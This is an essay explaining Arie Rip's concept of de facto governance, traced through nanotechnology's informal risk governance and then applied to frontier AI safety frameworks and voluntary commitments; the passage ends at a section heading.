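# Arie Rip's concept of de facto governance, applied to AI

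## What Rip meant by de facto governance

De facto governance, a concept from science and technology studies (which examines how technology and society shape each other), refers to patterns that steer what people and organisations do around a technology, although no one actor is responsible for the whole arrangement. Arie Rip, a scholar at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, developed the concept around 2010 for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. Artificial intelligence has gone through a comparable period, in which developers made public pledges and published frontier safety frameworks (policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they apply), mostly ahead of legislation. *Arie Rip, Nanotechnology and Its Governance* (Simons, 2023), a review of a book of Rip's essays, names AI among the later fields to which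 the essays are relevant. No published study seems to apply the concept systematically to the most advanced AI systems, so applying it to them extends Rip's argument.

Rip started out as a chemist. Simons writes that the student protests of the 1960s drew him into philosophy and later sociology. His early work dealt with chemists' responsibilities to society. In his later work on nanotechnology, he describes himself as an anthropologist among nanoscientists. He wants to map how the people in a field already govern it, and has little interest in prescribing how they should. The University of Twente's 2011 *Symposium in Honour of Arie Rip* divided his work into two strands, one on science and innovation policy and the other on how societies anticipate and accommodate new technologies.

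In the 2000s, regulators faced what Rip (2010), in *De facto Governance of Nanotechnologies*, calls "structural uncertainties" about what nanotechnology would eventually do and what risks it would carry. Agencies in Europe and the United States reviewed their existing rules and considered voluntary reporting by firms as a transitional measure. *Regulatory Governance Approaches for Emerging Technologies*, a chapter in a 2017 volume that Rip co-edited, points out that general obligations such as tort law (liability for harm done to others) also apply to new technologies, and that further rules apply once products reach the market. But it was unclear whether those rules could cope with risks that nobody could yet describe.

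Rip was struck by how much governance was going on anyway, "without any particular actor being responsible for the emerging governance arrangements". In *De facto governance*, an article on climate engineering, Gupta and Möller (2018) quote the chapter's definition: scattered actions and interactions that "add up to outcomes at the collective level" and function there as governance arrangements. The article also forms part of Möller's doctoral thesis, *The Emergent Politics of Geoengineering* (2019). Rip's chapter reappeared in two collections of his essays, *Futures of Science and Technology in Society* (2018) and *Nanotechnology and its governance* (2019).

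### Entanglement, and how much it determines

*Processes of entanglement*, another essay from the same period, discusses how scattered actions add up. In it, Rip borrows a phrase from the sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, "associations that last longer than the interactions that formed them". Actors who keep dealing with one another come to depend on each other, until they can no longer move independently. Rip calls this entanglement. It can occur even between enemies, as in his example of a battlefield, where the two sides have to recognise each other as the enemy for the battle to proceed at all.

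Entanglement turns a "hot" situation, in which everything is still fluid, into a "cold" one with stable patterns. People working on a new technology know from earlier technologies that this cooling will come, and act accordingly. For example, firms fight over which design will become dominant because they expect one to. This competition helps produce the stability they expected.

Rip makes a modest claim and a much stronger one about such patterns. The modest claim, which he holds throughout, is that much governing happens without a governor. The stronger claim is that this governing "to a large extent determines what actually happens". He makes it about the debate over the risks of nanoparticles, where firms took precautions or dropped nanoparticles, and campaign groups commented, in addition to what regulators did. The essay does not compare this with what regulation achieved in the same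 years, so the stronger claim is best read as an experienced observer's judgement of one case.

Elsewhere Rip is more guarded, arguing that present patterns already contain much of what comes next, but that choices and contingencies remain. Actors are "softly determined", and once they understand a pattern they may try to undermine it. Rip and Voß reach a similar position in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology* (2013), which discusses broad labels such as "nanotechnology" that tie research to funding and public concerns. Once such a term is in place, nobody can escape it, "or only at a cost". Rip's evidence probably supports no more than the claim that departing from a pattern remains possible but becomes harder.

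### Governing without an aim

Rip and Voß think researchers overlook this kind of governance because of where they start. The term "governance" was supposed to move attention away from government alone, but many studies, they argue, keep a top-down bias, treating government steering as the standard case and everything else as a modification of it. Rip and Voß would start with what is happening anyway, and then ask how people modulate it with public interests in mind.

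Rip's de facto governance includes patterns that can steer people even though nobody aimed to create them. This separates it from definitions of governing that only leave out the state. *Governing as Governance* (Kooiman, 2003), for example, defines governing very inclusively, as all interactions of public and private actors "aimed at solving societal problems or creating societal opportunities". This definition doesn't require a government, but it still requires an aim.

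The same point separates de facto governance, which nobody drafts, from three better-known forms of governance that people draft in order to change behaviour. De jure governance is steering by explicit rules that an authority has adopted, such as laws and regulations. In self-regulation, an industry or profession sets rules for its own members. Soft law consists of codes, guidelines and pledges that create expectations but that no court will enforce as law.

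Deliberate and de facto governance mix in practice, most of all in soft law. Discussing the voluntary schemes under which British and American environmental agencies invited firms to report, Rip remarks that the force of soft law "derives from the entanglements that emerge". Firms may therefore keep to a written code of conduct for reasons that nobody designed. Suppose a firm follows a code because its insurer, customers and rivals all expect it to. The code is soft law, and the expectations are de facto governance. Such expectations can also become formal rules. At the University of Twente symposium, Bärbel Dorbeck-Jung quoted Max Weber's remark that what people have in fact handed down has everywhere been the father of what counts as valid.

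Rip nowhere lists criteria for telling when a pattern amounts to de facto governance. The following three-part test is a reconstruction from his texts, chiefly the entanglement essay:

1. The pattern constrains or enables what actors do.
2. It outlasts the interactions that produced it.
3. No single actor's design accounts for it.

One case that qualifies is the "waiting game" that Rip and his co-authors describe in *Dual dynamics of promises, and waiting games around emerging nanotechnologies*. Grand, open-ended promises about nanotechnology influenced policy debates but gave companies no definite demand to build for, so companies held back from investing in concrete products. The hesitation was structural and persistent, and nobody had planned it, including the people making the promises.

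The European technology platform on nanomedicine, by contrast, did not pass this test when Rip wrote about it, because it had not shown that it could outlast its meetings. Directors from Philips and Siemens led it and interest in the field was strong, but Rip judged that it was still only a space where people met, with "no entanglement with dynamics of its own".

### Is everything governance?

Rip's concept is open to the criticism that it is too broad to exclude anything. Lyall and Tait make this kind of criticism of the wider literature in *Beyond the limits to governance* (2019). They call governance a "highly plastic" concept that scholars have sometimes adopted uncritically, and they argue that an "all-pervasive" notion of it has limits. Simons makes a related criticism of Rip directly, arguing that Rip's 2019 collection doesn't explain the word "governance" and that much of what Rip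 maps there might more correctly be called an "economy of promises", Richard Jones's phrase.

Part of the reply is that the test excludes some things. A statute fails because a legislature designed it, and so does a conference that changes nothing afterwards. Researchers can also check for such patterns empirically. *Tracing emerging irreversibilities in emerging technologies* sets out a way to do this by tracking expectations and agenda-building at the levels of the research group, the technological field and society. The paper applies the method to one use of nanotechnology, where it is meant to identify the first patterns that reduce openness and then constrain and enable later work.

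The test is still too broad, however. A market price constrains buyers, outlasts any one sale and has no designer, but few people would call it governance. Rip's suggestion, quoted by Gupta and Möller, helps here. He proposes looking at the consequences for legitimacy, for governability and for "the directions that are pushed". On that reading, a pattern counts as governance when it changes which uses of a technology people accept, how far anyone can steer it, or where development goes. Prices will sometimes still qualify. The border remains a matter of judgement, and anyone using the concept should say what a given pattern steers.

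### Who steers when nobody is responsible?

Another worry is political, since "nobody is responsible" is a convenient claim for whoever has the most influence. Koechlin reports a criticism, associated with Renate Mayntz and Claus Offe, that theories of governance tend to overlook the power relations that affect who is represented and who takes part. The existence of governance also doesn't mean that it is good. Kurath, in *Nanotechnology governance*, found that most of the governance approaches and public engagement projects she analysed only partly met her standard of "social robustness", and that the turn to governance had not yet made nanotechnology's development more democratic or responsible.

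Rip and Voß do consider power. They treat an umbrella term as an arena in which people fight over definitions, access and money, and they add that its later routine use works because those fights are no longer visible. Gupta and Möller go further and use the concept to look for the people doing the steering. They argue that climate engineering, meaning deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, already had governance from sources that are "unacknowledged and unrecognized as seeking to govern", although most writers on it had described a field without any. This alters Rip's idea somewhat, because he describes an arrangement without a governor.

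They proposed expert assessments from eminent scientific bodies as a source of de facto governance. They examined a 2009 report by Britain's Royal Society and a 2015 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, and identified one act of classification in each. They then looked for the effects of each classification on research programmes, funding, the make-up of research communities and the debate about governance.

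The Royal Society report, written by twelve scientists, divided climate engineering into removing carbon dioxide from the air and reflecting sunlight back into space, and judged removal preferable in most respects. It could instead have separated techniques used within one country's territory from those used in the global commons, which would have drawn more attention to legal and land-rights questions. But the physical division was widely adopted. Parliamentary bodies in Britain, the United States and Germany held inquiries that prominently cited the report, and almost all the research projects that Gupta and Möller charted used its two categories. A Chinese project used them in its definitions but organised its research by land, atmosphere and ocean, which suggests that the standard division was hard to avoid even for people who had a more useful one.

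As a result, work on governance concentrated on reflecting sunlight, and carbon removal received little ethical or legal attention until the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had covered it extensively in its 2014 assessment. The discussion also became more technical. At a 2017 conference on climate engineering in Berlin, governance was a theme in 11 of 39 sessions, but the session descriptions used the word "justice" twice and "power" once.

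The National Academy report classified small outdoor experiments on reflecting sunlight separately from large field trials, and held that existing scientific norms were enough to govern some of the small ones. Two years later, Harvard researchers announced an outdoor experiment and cited the academy in support. That November, members of a congressional committee cited the report repeatedly at a hearing.

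All this is better evidence of uptake than of cause. Versions of the distinction between removal and reflection had appeared in print since at least the early 1990s, and Harvard's plans were public before the academy reported. Gupta and Möller say they are not positing linear causal relationships. Their political point, which still holds, is that a committee can help to order a whole field while presenting its work as a summary of the science, and so avoid the oversight that a regulation, or even an openly declared voluntary scheme, would attract. They leave open who gains power as a result.

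Their case also shows that the third condition of the test, "no single designer", can be met even when some people influence the result far more than others. Twelve people wrote the categories and plainly had more influence than most. But it took funders, parliaments, an intergovernmental panel and hundreds of researchers to make those categories hard to avoid, and none of them designed that outcome.

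### Modulation from within

Rip thinks that using knowledge of how entanglement works to steer the whole process "will be counterproductive", because every actor who tries to enrol others has to accommodate them in turn. He also finds it too passive to conclude that nothing can be done. "Embedded modulation of ongoing entanglements is the best one can do", he concludes, meaning small adjustments by people who are themselves part of the process.

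People can still adjust better if they understand the process. In the contest over the successor to the DVD, companies drew lessons from the earlier war over video-recording standards. Rip and his colleagues tried to encourage this kind of learning through what they call constructive technology assessment. They brought together people involved in a new technology and gave them scenarios of how their choices might become entangled, so that they could take this into account while the situation was still fluid. Colleagues at Twente later developed a related idea called "tentative governance". *Tentative Governance of Emerging Science and Technology* (Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad, 2019) starts from the observation that would-be governors often face arrangements too complex for them to achieve their aims directly.

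Scholars who study these patterns are also part of them. Rip and Voß had both worked in the fields they wrote about, and some of the new funding had paid for their projects. They concede that even a critical article about "nanotechnology" helps make it more real.

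## How informal governance formed around nanotechnology

In his essay on entanglement, Rip describes several mechanisms, usually operating at the same time, that tie together separate actions around a new technology. His main example is the debate over whether nanoparticles, which are less than about 100 billionths of a metre across, could harm people or the environment. Between 2002 and 2004, this possible harm went from a fringe worry to a concern that companies, regulators and campaign groups all took seriously, although no government had yet passed a law about it.

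### How nanoparticle risk got onto the agenda

Two reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers) published reports on the risks of nanotechnology. Munich Re's report of January 2002 drew almost no response, but Swiss Re's *Nanotechnology*, published in spring 2004, drew a worldwide response. Rip and van Amerom write in *Emerging de facto agendas surrounding nanotechnology* that Swiss Re's report shifted the balance "irreversibly".

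Rip and van Amerom also reconstruct what happened in between. In March 2002, scientists at Rice University told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that engineered nanomaterials might accumulate in the human body. In July, the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, proposed that companies stop making such materials until people knew more about their effects. The following January, it called for a formal moratorium on commercial production. Promoters of nanotechnology denied that there were risks and that anyone should listen to the ETC Group. When Greenpeace UK published a fairly mild report in July 2003, a spokesman for the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry association, called it "industrial terrorism".

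But more people kept getting involved in the dispute. Witnesses raised the issue before the US Congress, the British government commissioned a study from the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, and toxicologists presented their first results. By the time Swiss Re published its report, people in several places could use it. Rip thinks this is what had changed since 2002. In his view, an intervention has repercussions only when the surrounding landscape is ready for it.

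Swiss Re neither made nanoparticles nor campaigned against them. It was what Rip calls a "third party", outside the chain of firms that develop and sell a technology, and it entered the debate because it was worried about its own losses. Swiss Re explained that existing insurance contracts generally already covered products containing nanoparticles, and that insurers could not yet estimate what claims might follow. In its report, it also asked whether asbestos, which had been a financial disaster for insurers, was a fair comparison. Industry spokesmen could dismiss the ETC Group as extremists, but it was much harder to say that about a reinsurer with a financial interest in the risks.

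Swiss Re's request was also easy to accept. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that the company wanted an open dialogue between industry, scientists, regulators and insurers. Swiss Re did not ask anyone to stop production. One of its risk experts, Annabelle Hett, said that the mere presence of nanoparticles posed no threat, and that too little research existed to say whether they were harmful.

Rip's explanation by timing is plausible, but the two reports also differed in content. Munich Re had written about risk in general terms. Rip and van Amerom also list it among those who pictured the danger as "grey goo", a scenario in which self-copying machines consume the Earth. Swiss Re set such machines aside as science fiction and focused on particles in products already or nearly on sale. A report as concrete as Swiss Re's might have done better than Munich Re's even in 2002.

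The agenda stabilised quickly after 2004. In October 2004, Rice University set up the International Council on Nanotechnology to deal with health and environmental risks. The NanoBusiness Alliance joined, as did campaign groups, regulators and firms such as DuPont and L'Oréal. By 2005, Sherwood Boehlert, a US congressman who had responded to the Greenpeace report with a remark about people "on the extreme", was calling for more risk research. Another insurer, Allianz, called for a precautionary approach, citing possible liability claims and product recalls.

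Rip calls this mechanism agenda-building. People cite scattered warnings and denials for their own purposes, and this produces a shared agenda that newcomers have to address. The agenda on nanoparticles focused narrowly on their safety, and some groups, including Greenpeace, complained that it left out wider questions about what the technology was for.

### Prudence and mutual dependence

Once the risks were a legitimate topic, firms had to guess how regulators and customers would react. Rip calls this prudent anticipation. Some firms carried on cautiously and showed interest in voluntary codes. Others took the word "nano" off their labels or stopped making the products. They worried that an accident with any product called "nano" would hurt all other products with that name. In April 2006, a German bathroom cleaner named Magic Nano made some users ill. According to Rip and van Amerom, people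 in the field worried first about nanotechnology's image. The aerosol turned out to be to blame, and the cleaner may not have contained any nanomaterial.

Campaign groups were anticipating too. The ETC Group listed grey goo among its concerns in 2003, but in July 2004 it denied ever having talked about it and blamed promoters of nanotechnology for spreading the idea. Rip and van Amerom interpret the denial as tactical, because raising grey goo could by then isolate a group from mainstream opinion. Fésüs (2009), in *Remarks on the emerging regulation methods of emerging nanotechnologies*, attributes the new willingness to discuss possible harms early to lessons from the fight over genetically modified crops.

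Individual guesses about other people's reactions led to a fairly uniform caution that nobody had negotiated. This behaviour is the basis for Rip's strong claim that informal responses largely determined what happened. The claim is hard to check because it is unclear how many firms dropped products.

Firms in a supply chain also depend on one another directly, and Rip treats this as the basic mechanism. It normally makes them conservative, because no firm can adopt a new material unless its suppliers and customers adjust too. But a powerful buyer who wants less uncertainty can push the whole chain to do more. In 2008 an association of Switzerland's largest retailers adopted a code that required suppliers to pass on safety data about nanomaterials. The code had no formal sanctions, but a supplier who ignored it could lose access to a large part of the Swiss market, so for suppliers it was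 not really voluntary (Mantovani, Porcari and Azzolini, 2010, *Synthesis report on codes of conduct, voluntary measures and practices*).

### Coordinating on a forecast

In anticipatory coordination, actors become aligned by adjusting to what they expect others, or the technology, to do. Rip's example is the international roadmap for semiconductors, which a consortium of firms revised every two years. The roadmap relied heavily on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.

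Making a chip takes equipment, materials and designs from many companies, all of which have to commit money years ahead. A company that plans for slower progress than the Moore's Law forecast will bring out an obsolete product, while one that plans for faster progress may find that its suppliers aren't ready. The safest course for each company is to aim at the forecast, and if they all do, the forecast tends to come true. Rip calls Moore's Law a self-fulfilling prophecy from the late 1970s onward. As more firms joined the consortium, the roadmap came to shape company strategies across the sector.

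Expectations could not remove physical limits, though. The roadmaps used the term "red brick walls" for points where nobody knew how to continue, and firms began to look for other directions, with names such as "More than Moore".

Roadmaps then became fashionable in other new fields, but Rip observes that many remained paper exercises. The European platform for nanoelectronics did better. The large companies leading it were also coordinating with their counterparts in North America and East Asia. A roadmap probably influences companies more when they already depend on each other's timing, as chipmakers do.

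### Entrepreneurs, meeting places and the shadow of hierarchy

Rip uses the term "linking-pin entrepreneurs" for people who connect different levels, such as laboratories, companies and ministries, whether or not they intend to. He gives Mary Lasker, who helped create the American "War on Cancer" programme of the 1970s, as one example of someone who builds an institution by working at several levels at once.

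Mihail Roco, an adviser on nanotechnology at the US National Science Foundation, played this role for nanotechnology. In 1997 he organised a meeting to bring together work from different federal agencies. An interagency group followed, and in 1998 it worked out the vision that became the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Rip and Voß find it striking that the initiative united agencies not known for wanting to collaborate. Roco offered them the prospect of a third industrial revolution, which scientists could use to request funding and officials could use to justify it. It helped that funding agencies in several countries were already taking stock of the field.

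People also need places to meet, such as conferences and consortia, where they learn what others intend and adjust their own plans. In July 2006 Swiss Re and the International Risk Governance Council, a Geneva foundation, held a conference near Zürich for officials, firms, campaigners and researchers. It marked the publication of a report on governing nanotechnology's risks that Roco had co-written. Swiss Re's *The Risk Governance of Nanotechnology* (2006) describes such dialogue as a way to explore poorly understood risks, and adds that an insurer has no wish to reject risk as such. Rip and van Amerom think mingling in the corridors mattered as well as the workshops, because people came to recognise one another's positions.

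Rip argues that the "shadow of hierarchy" has its effect in such places. The phrase comes from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf and refers to how the possibility of government intervention affects voluntary arrangements. In Rip's version, the government doesn't have to threaten anyone, because the participants bring up that possibility themselves. If a company persuades its competitors to accept a code by warning that regulators will otherwise write a stricter one, it commits itself to the idea that the code must satisfy regulators, and others can hold it to that. Promises about the future work similarly, since people can later ask what became of them.

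### How "nanotechnology" gained its force

The word "nanotechnology" existed long before it had much influence. Rip and Voß trace it to 1974, but in the 1990s most researchers in the area were content to call their work materials science or chemistry. Britain's National Initiative on Nanotechnology, which began in 1986, failed to interest industry. That same year, the inventors of the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image single atoms, won a Nobel Prize. Neither the press release nor their lecture mentioned nanotechnology, though people later listed the prize among the field's milestones.

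President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in early 2000. Rip and Voß call this a "clinching" event because it joined a supply of research to a demand for it. Scientists needed money for their work, policymakers wanted to fund something with a visible benefit to society, and the label "nanotechnology" was broad enough to suit both.

Governments then entered a funding race, comparing their spending with America's and arguing that they must not fall behind. Swiss Re put public research funding at more than $3 billion worldwide in 2003. Scientists put "nano" into their grant proposals, and institutes put it into their names. Publishers had launched 18 "nano" journals by 1998 and 165 by 2010. Products came more slowly. Rip and Voß say there was no matching innovation race, and that venture capitalists started to withdraw after the initial enthusiasm.

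Scientists who had benefited from the label later came under pressure because of it. The first Dutch national research consortium, which ran from 2003 to 2010, could present its work as basic research with some possible applications. Its successor had to organise much of its research around energy, water, health and food, and faced political pressure to spend 15% of its budget on risk-related research.

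Once the label brought in money, it mattered who could use it. The American engineer Eric Drexler had promoted a much more radical idea of nanotechnology since the 1980s. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described "molecular assemblers", machines that would build products atom by atom and could also copy themselves. If each copy took 1,000 seconds to make, one machine would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. In less than two days the machines would outweigh the Earth, a scenario that gave rise to the idea of "grey goo".

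Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist whom Drexler's vision had once inspired, attacked it in 2001. He argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to place single atoms precisely and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that the design did not depend on such fingers, and that living cells already assemble molecules. Rip and van Amerom consider the exchange partly inconclusive, but American officials and businesses treated it as a victory for Smalley. A bill in Congress had called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing" was feasible. The final act of December 2003 replaced that term with "molecular self-assembly," which also covers ordinary chemistry.

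The public image of the field changed in the same period. Lösch studied the pictures in popular accounts of nanotechnology and found that everyday scenes with improved products replaced futuristic images of tiny machines inside the body. The German research ministry took some of the new scenes from a Siemens company magazine.

Grey goo was a convenient reason to exclude Drexler, and his exclusion made grey goo easier to dismiss. But the idea of building things molecule by molecule survived. By 2007 a British research council had granted £2.5 million to a project that aimed to do this by another method. So the pattern seems to have blocked Drexler and his programme more firmly than it blocked this line of research.

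### Codes and reporting schemes

From 2006 onward, governments, firms and campaign groups wrote down some of what they now expected of each other. Mantovani and colleagues surveyed these documents in September 2010.

| Scheme | What it involved | Result by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| British voluntary reporting scheme, 2006–2008 | The environment department invited makers and users of engineered nanomaterials to submit data | Thirteen responses |
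| US Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, from 2008 | The EPA asked firms for existing data and, in a second part, for new testing | About 90% of the different nanoscale materials likely to be on the market went unreported |
| DuPont and Environmental Defense risk framework, 2007 | Six steps, from describing a material and its intended use to regularly reviewing the risk assessment | Praise for its thoroughness, and criticism that it suited large companies better |
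| European Commission code of conduct, 2008 | Principles for responsible research, including precaution and accountability | No country surveyed had formally adopted it, though the Netherlands was making compliance a condition of funding |
| Responsible NanoCode, 2008 | Seven principles for company boards, from a British group that included the Royal Society | Little implementation |

The reporting schemes fell short of their own aims. The British government received thirteen responses, too few to work out what research was needed. The EPA said its programme had improved its knowledge, but found that companies had not reported nearly two-thirds of the chemical substances on which commercial nanomaterials are based. It concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. Companies that reported took on extra work that their competitors could avoid without losing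 anything.

The codes had similar problems. Bowman and Hodge (2009), in *Counting on codes*, examined five of them and concluded that they lacked explicit standards for independent monitoring and had no sanctions for poor compliance. Bowman and Hodge still saw potential in them where knowledge was uncertain and governments were involved, and expected them to become the "first cut" of a new governance regime. Bowman and Gilligan, in *The Private Dimension in the Regulation of Nanotechnologies*, say that self-regulation needs credibility, transparency, independent oversight and sanctions to work.

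Rip's argument that soft law gets its force from entanglement fits this record quite well. The Swiss retailers' code also had no formal sanctions or independent checks, but suppliers had a strong commercial reason to follow it. Few firms had a comparable reason to fill in a government form. The informal process was therefore good at determining what people discussed but much worse at getting companies to disclose what they knew.

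Little of this had become binding law by 2010. Mantovani and colleagues found only one approved law with specific requirements for nanotechnology products, the European Union's 2009 regulation on cosmetics. Governments were also moving towards compulsory reporting. France had legislated for compulsory declarations and Canada was planning a compulsory survey, but neither country had implemented its measure. Australia's chemicals regulator complained that few firms took part in its voluntary scheme, and considered starting with voluntary reporting and making it compulsory later.

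### Responsibility in technical choices

In *De facto Governance of Nanotechnologies*, Rip speculates that firms and laboratories might absorb the demand for "responsible development" so thoroughly that it would shape their technical choices and product strategies. Responsibility would then no longer depend on anyone checking compliance with a code.

Bayer's code advised using nanomaterials in pastes, granules or composites where possible. Colorobbia, an Italian ceramics company, developed a way of making nanomaterials in liquid, so that there was no loose powder for workers to inhale. According to Mantovani and colleagues, this method also made it simpler to scale up production, so safety may not have been the only reason Colorobbia kept it.

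In most places, "responsible" came to mean something more modest. Rip and van Amerom found that in practice it meant transparency, some public engagement and, in industry, safe handling. A company can do all of this without reconsidering what it makes. In 2011, Armin Grunwald reviewed ten years of research on nanotechnology and society. He concluded that this work had probably helped make nanotechnology seem normal, but had not achieved its aim of directly shaping how the technology developed. Rip's conjecture therefore looks right about some production methods, but mostly wrong so far about which technologies people chose to develop. The underlying conflict also remains, and *Too Enabling to Fail* (Surber, 2025) traces tensions between nanotechnology's safety and the pressure to innovate.

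## How the informal rules of frontier AI formed

Much of the informal governance of advanced AI has grown around one rule: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, named such rules "if-then commitments". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports his argument that they let people prepare for catastrophic risks without agreeing on whether the risks are imminent. This probably helped the rule spread. Chipmakers who coordinated on Moore's Law all had to plan for the same forecast, whereas a developer who thinks dangerous models are decades away can accept an if-then commitment and expect it to require little for now.

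### From ethics codes to a White House pledge

AI had many informal rules before 2023. *Good governance as a response to discontents?* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 84 sets of ethics guidelines from governments, companies and professional bodies. It also examines 49 policy documents from 2016 to 2018, whose writers were enthusiastic about ethics codes but worried that regulation would stifle innovation. Critics such as Brent Mittelstadt thought the principles were too vague to guide practice, and argued that companies' declarations gave policymakers a reason not to legislate.

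The voluntary commitments the White House announced in July 2023 were more specific. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test models before release, with outside help, for risks such as biological misuse and cyberattacks. They also promised to protect model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, share information about risks and report publicly on what their models could do. Several promises applied only to future models more powerful than any already released. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, which made the prospect of state regulation, or the "shadow of hierarchy", explicit in the text.

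This pledge fails the three-part test for de facto governance because it was deliberately designed. White House officials convened the companies and agreed on a common text with them, which makes the pledge soft law. The wider pattern is a better example of de facto governance. The companies had promised to set up or join a forum on safety standards, and within days Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta later joined, and Zhang and colleagues write that the members have agreed to share risk and safety information.

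The pattern also continued after the officials who had brokered the pledge left office. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but several companies published their first safety frameworks the following month.

### How the rule moved between organisations

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to pause the development of larger models, or delay their release, whenever their capabilities outran its safety procedures. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out a version for any developer. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, was then called ARC Evals. The idea seems to have come from ARC Evals, which Anthropic credited with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework that had inspired its own.

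METR was discussing such policies with several parties at the time, so it could carry the rule from one organisation to another. People also moved between these organisations. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC Evals' parent organisation, had worked at OpenAI and joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, had also worked at OpenAI, and Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. These people fit Rip's description of linking-pin entrepreneurs.

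Anthropic and METR were both thinking about regulation. Anthropic's first policy referred to proposals on responsible AI development in Britain, the European Union and the United States. METR expected that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that voluntary commitments would not be enough. Anthropic hoped to inspire policymakers and other companies, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) it still wanted its approach to be "exportable".

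Rip thought that the nanotechnology risk framework by DuPont and Environmental Defense might become a model for government regulation. Anthropic and METR were likewise offering regulators something to copy. Mittelstadt's criticism of ethics codes could also apply here, but it is hard for outsiders to tell, because a company can publish much the same document whether it wants a good law or no law.

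The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and listed "responsible capability scaling" among the practices. Anthropic welcomed this in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both had the same basic structure as Anthropic's policy but used their own names for the thresholds. That looks like imitation between rivals, though the sequence alone can't show whether competition, staff with shared views or government requests mattered most.

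### Seoul and its deadline

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

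The deadline seems to have prompted many of them to publish frameworks. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve companies, and some of the new documents, including Cohere's framework and xAI's draft, were dated February. Seoul was a meeting place in Rip's sense, and companies there also promised to publish by a set date, in front of governments and competitors who could check whether they had done so.

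The number of companies with frameworks then stopped growing, at least for a while, and METR still counted twelve in December 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number for companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025. Zhang and colleagues, in a paper for a June 2026 conference, had no later count. They say eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, although METR notes that IBM and Samsung had released similar documents.

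None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had published one, but the idea had reached China in other forms. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised through a state-backed industry alliance to assess models for safety before release. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released a framework for developers to adopt. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can trigger restrictions on further development or release.

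### How a framework works

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes in its December 2025 comparison, contains a fairly clear example of an if-then rule. For biological and chemical weapons, it works like this:

1. OpenAI describes how a model could lead to severe harm, and an internal safety group reviews and approves the description.
2. It sets a threshold. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021.
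3. It tests whether the model reaches that level. The tests have to bring out the model's full abilities, since a half-hearted test could miss a dangerous one.
4. If the model reaches the threshold, OpenAI does not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also has to apply security controls while developing the model.

A higher level, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, even if it has no plans to release it.

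Tests are rarely conclusive, so much depends on what a developer does when it is unsure. Zhang and colleagues report that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for such weapons, so it added protections against theft of the weights and against attempts to bypass the model's restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year for similar reasons. This is good evidence that the rule affects what companies do, but the companies were still judging their own models and deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

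METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks, and its two counts from 2025 show which ones had spread.

| Element | Frameworks with it, March 2025 | Frameworks with it, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | 12 |
| Safeguards on released models | 11 | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
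| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
| Tests that bring out full capabilities | 7 | 7 |

All twelve companies promised some safeguards and said how they would update their policies. Fewer said when they would stop developing a model, which could cost them far more. By METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, so more companies had published a framework than had adopted the if-then rule itself.

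Companies with thresholds also defined them differently. OpenAI's baseline was the tools available in 2021, an earlier Anthropic text used the online resources available in 2023, and Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. The same test result could therefore trigger new safeguards at one company and none at another.

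In his essay on entanglement, Rip discusses "boundary objects", which are loose enough to link different groups while each group uses its own, stricter version. His example, taken from earlier research, is a bird species, which means somewhat different things to biologists, bird watchers and museums. Frontier safety frameworks are similar, because companies, evaluators and governments can all discuss them as one kind of document even though their contents differ. METR's comparison probably makes the frameworks more alike, because it gives companies a list of elements that others expect to find.

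### "Frontier AI" as an umbrella term

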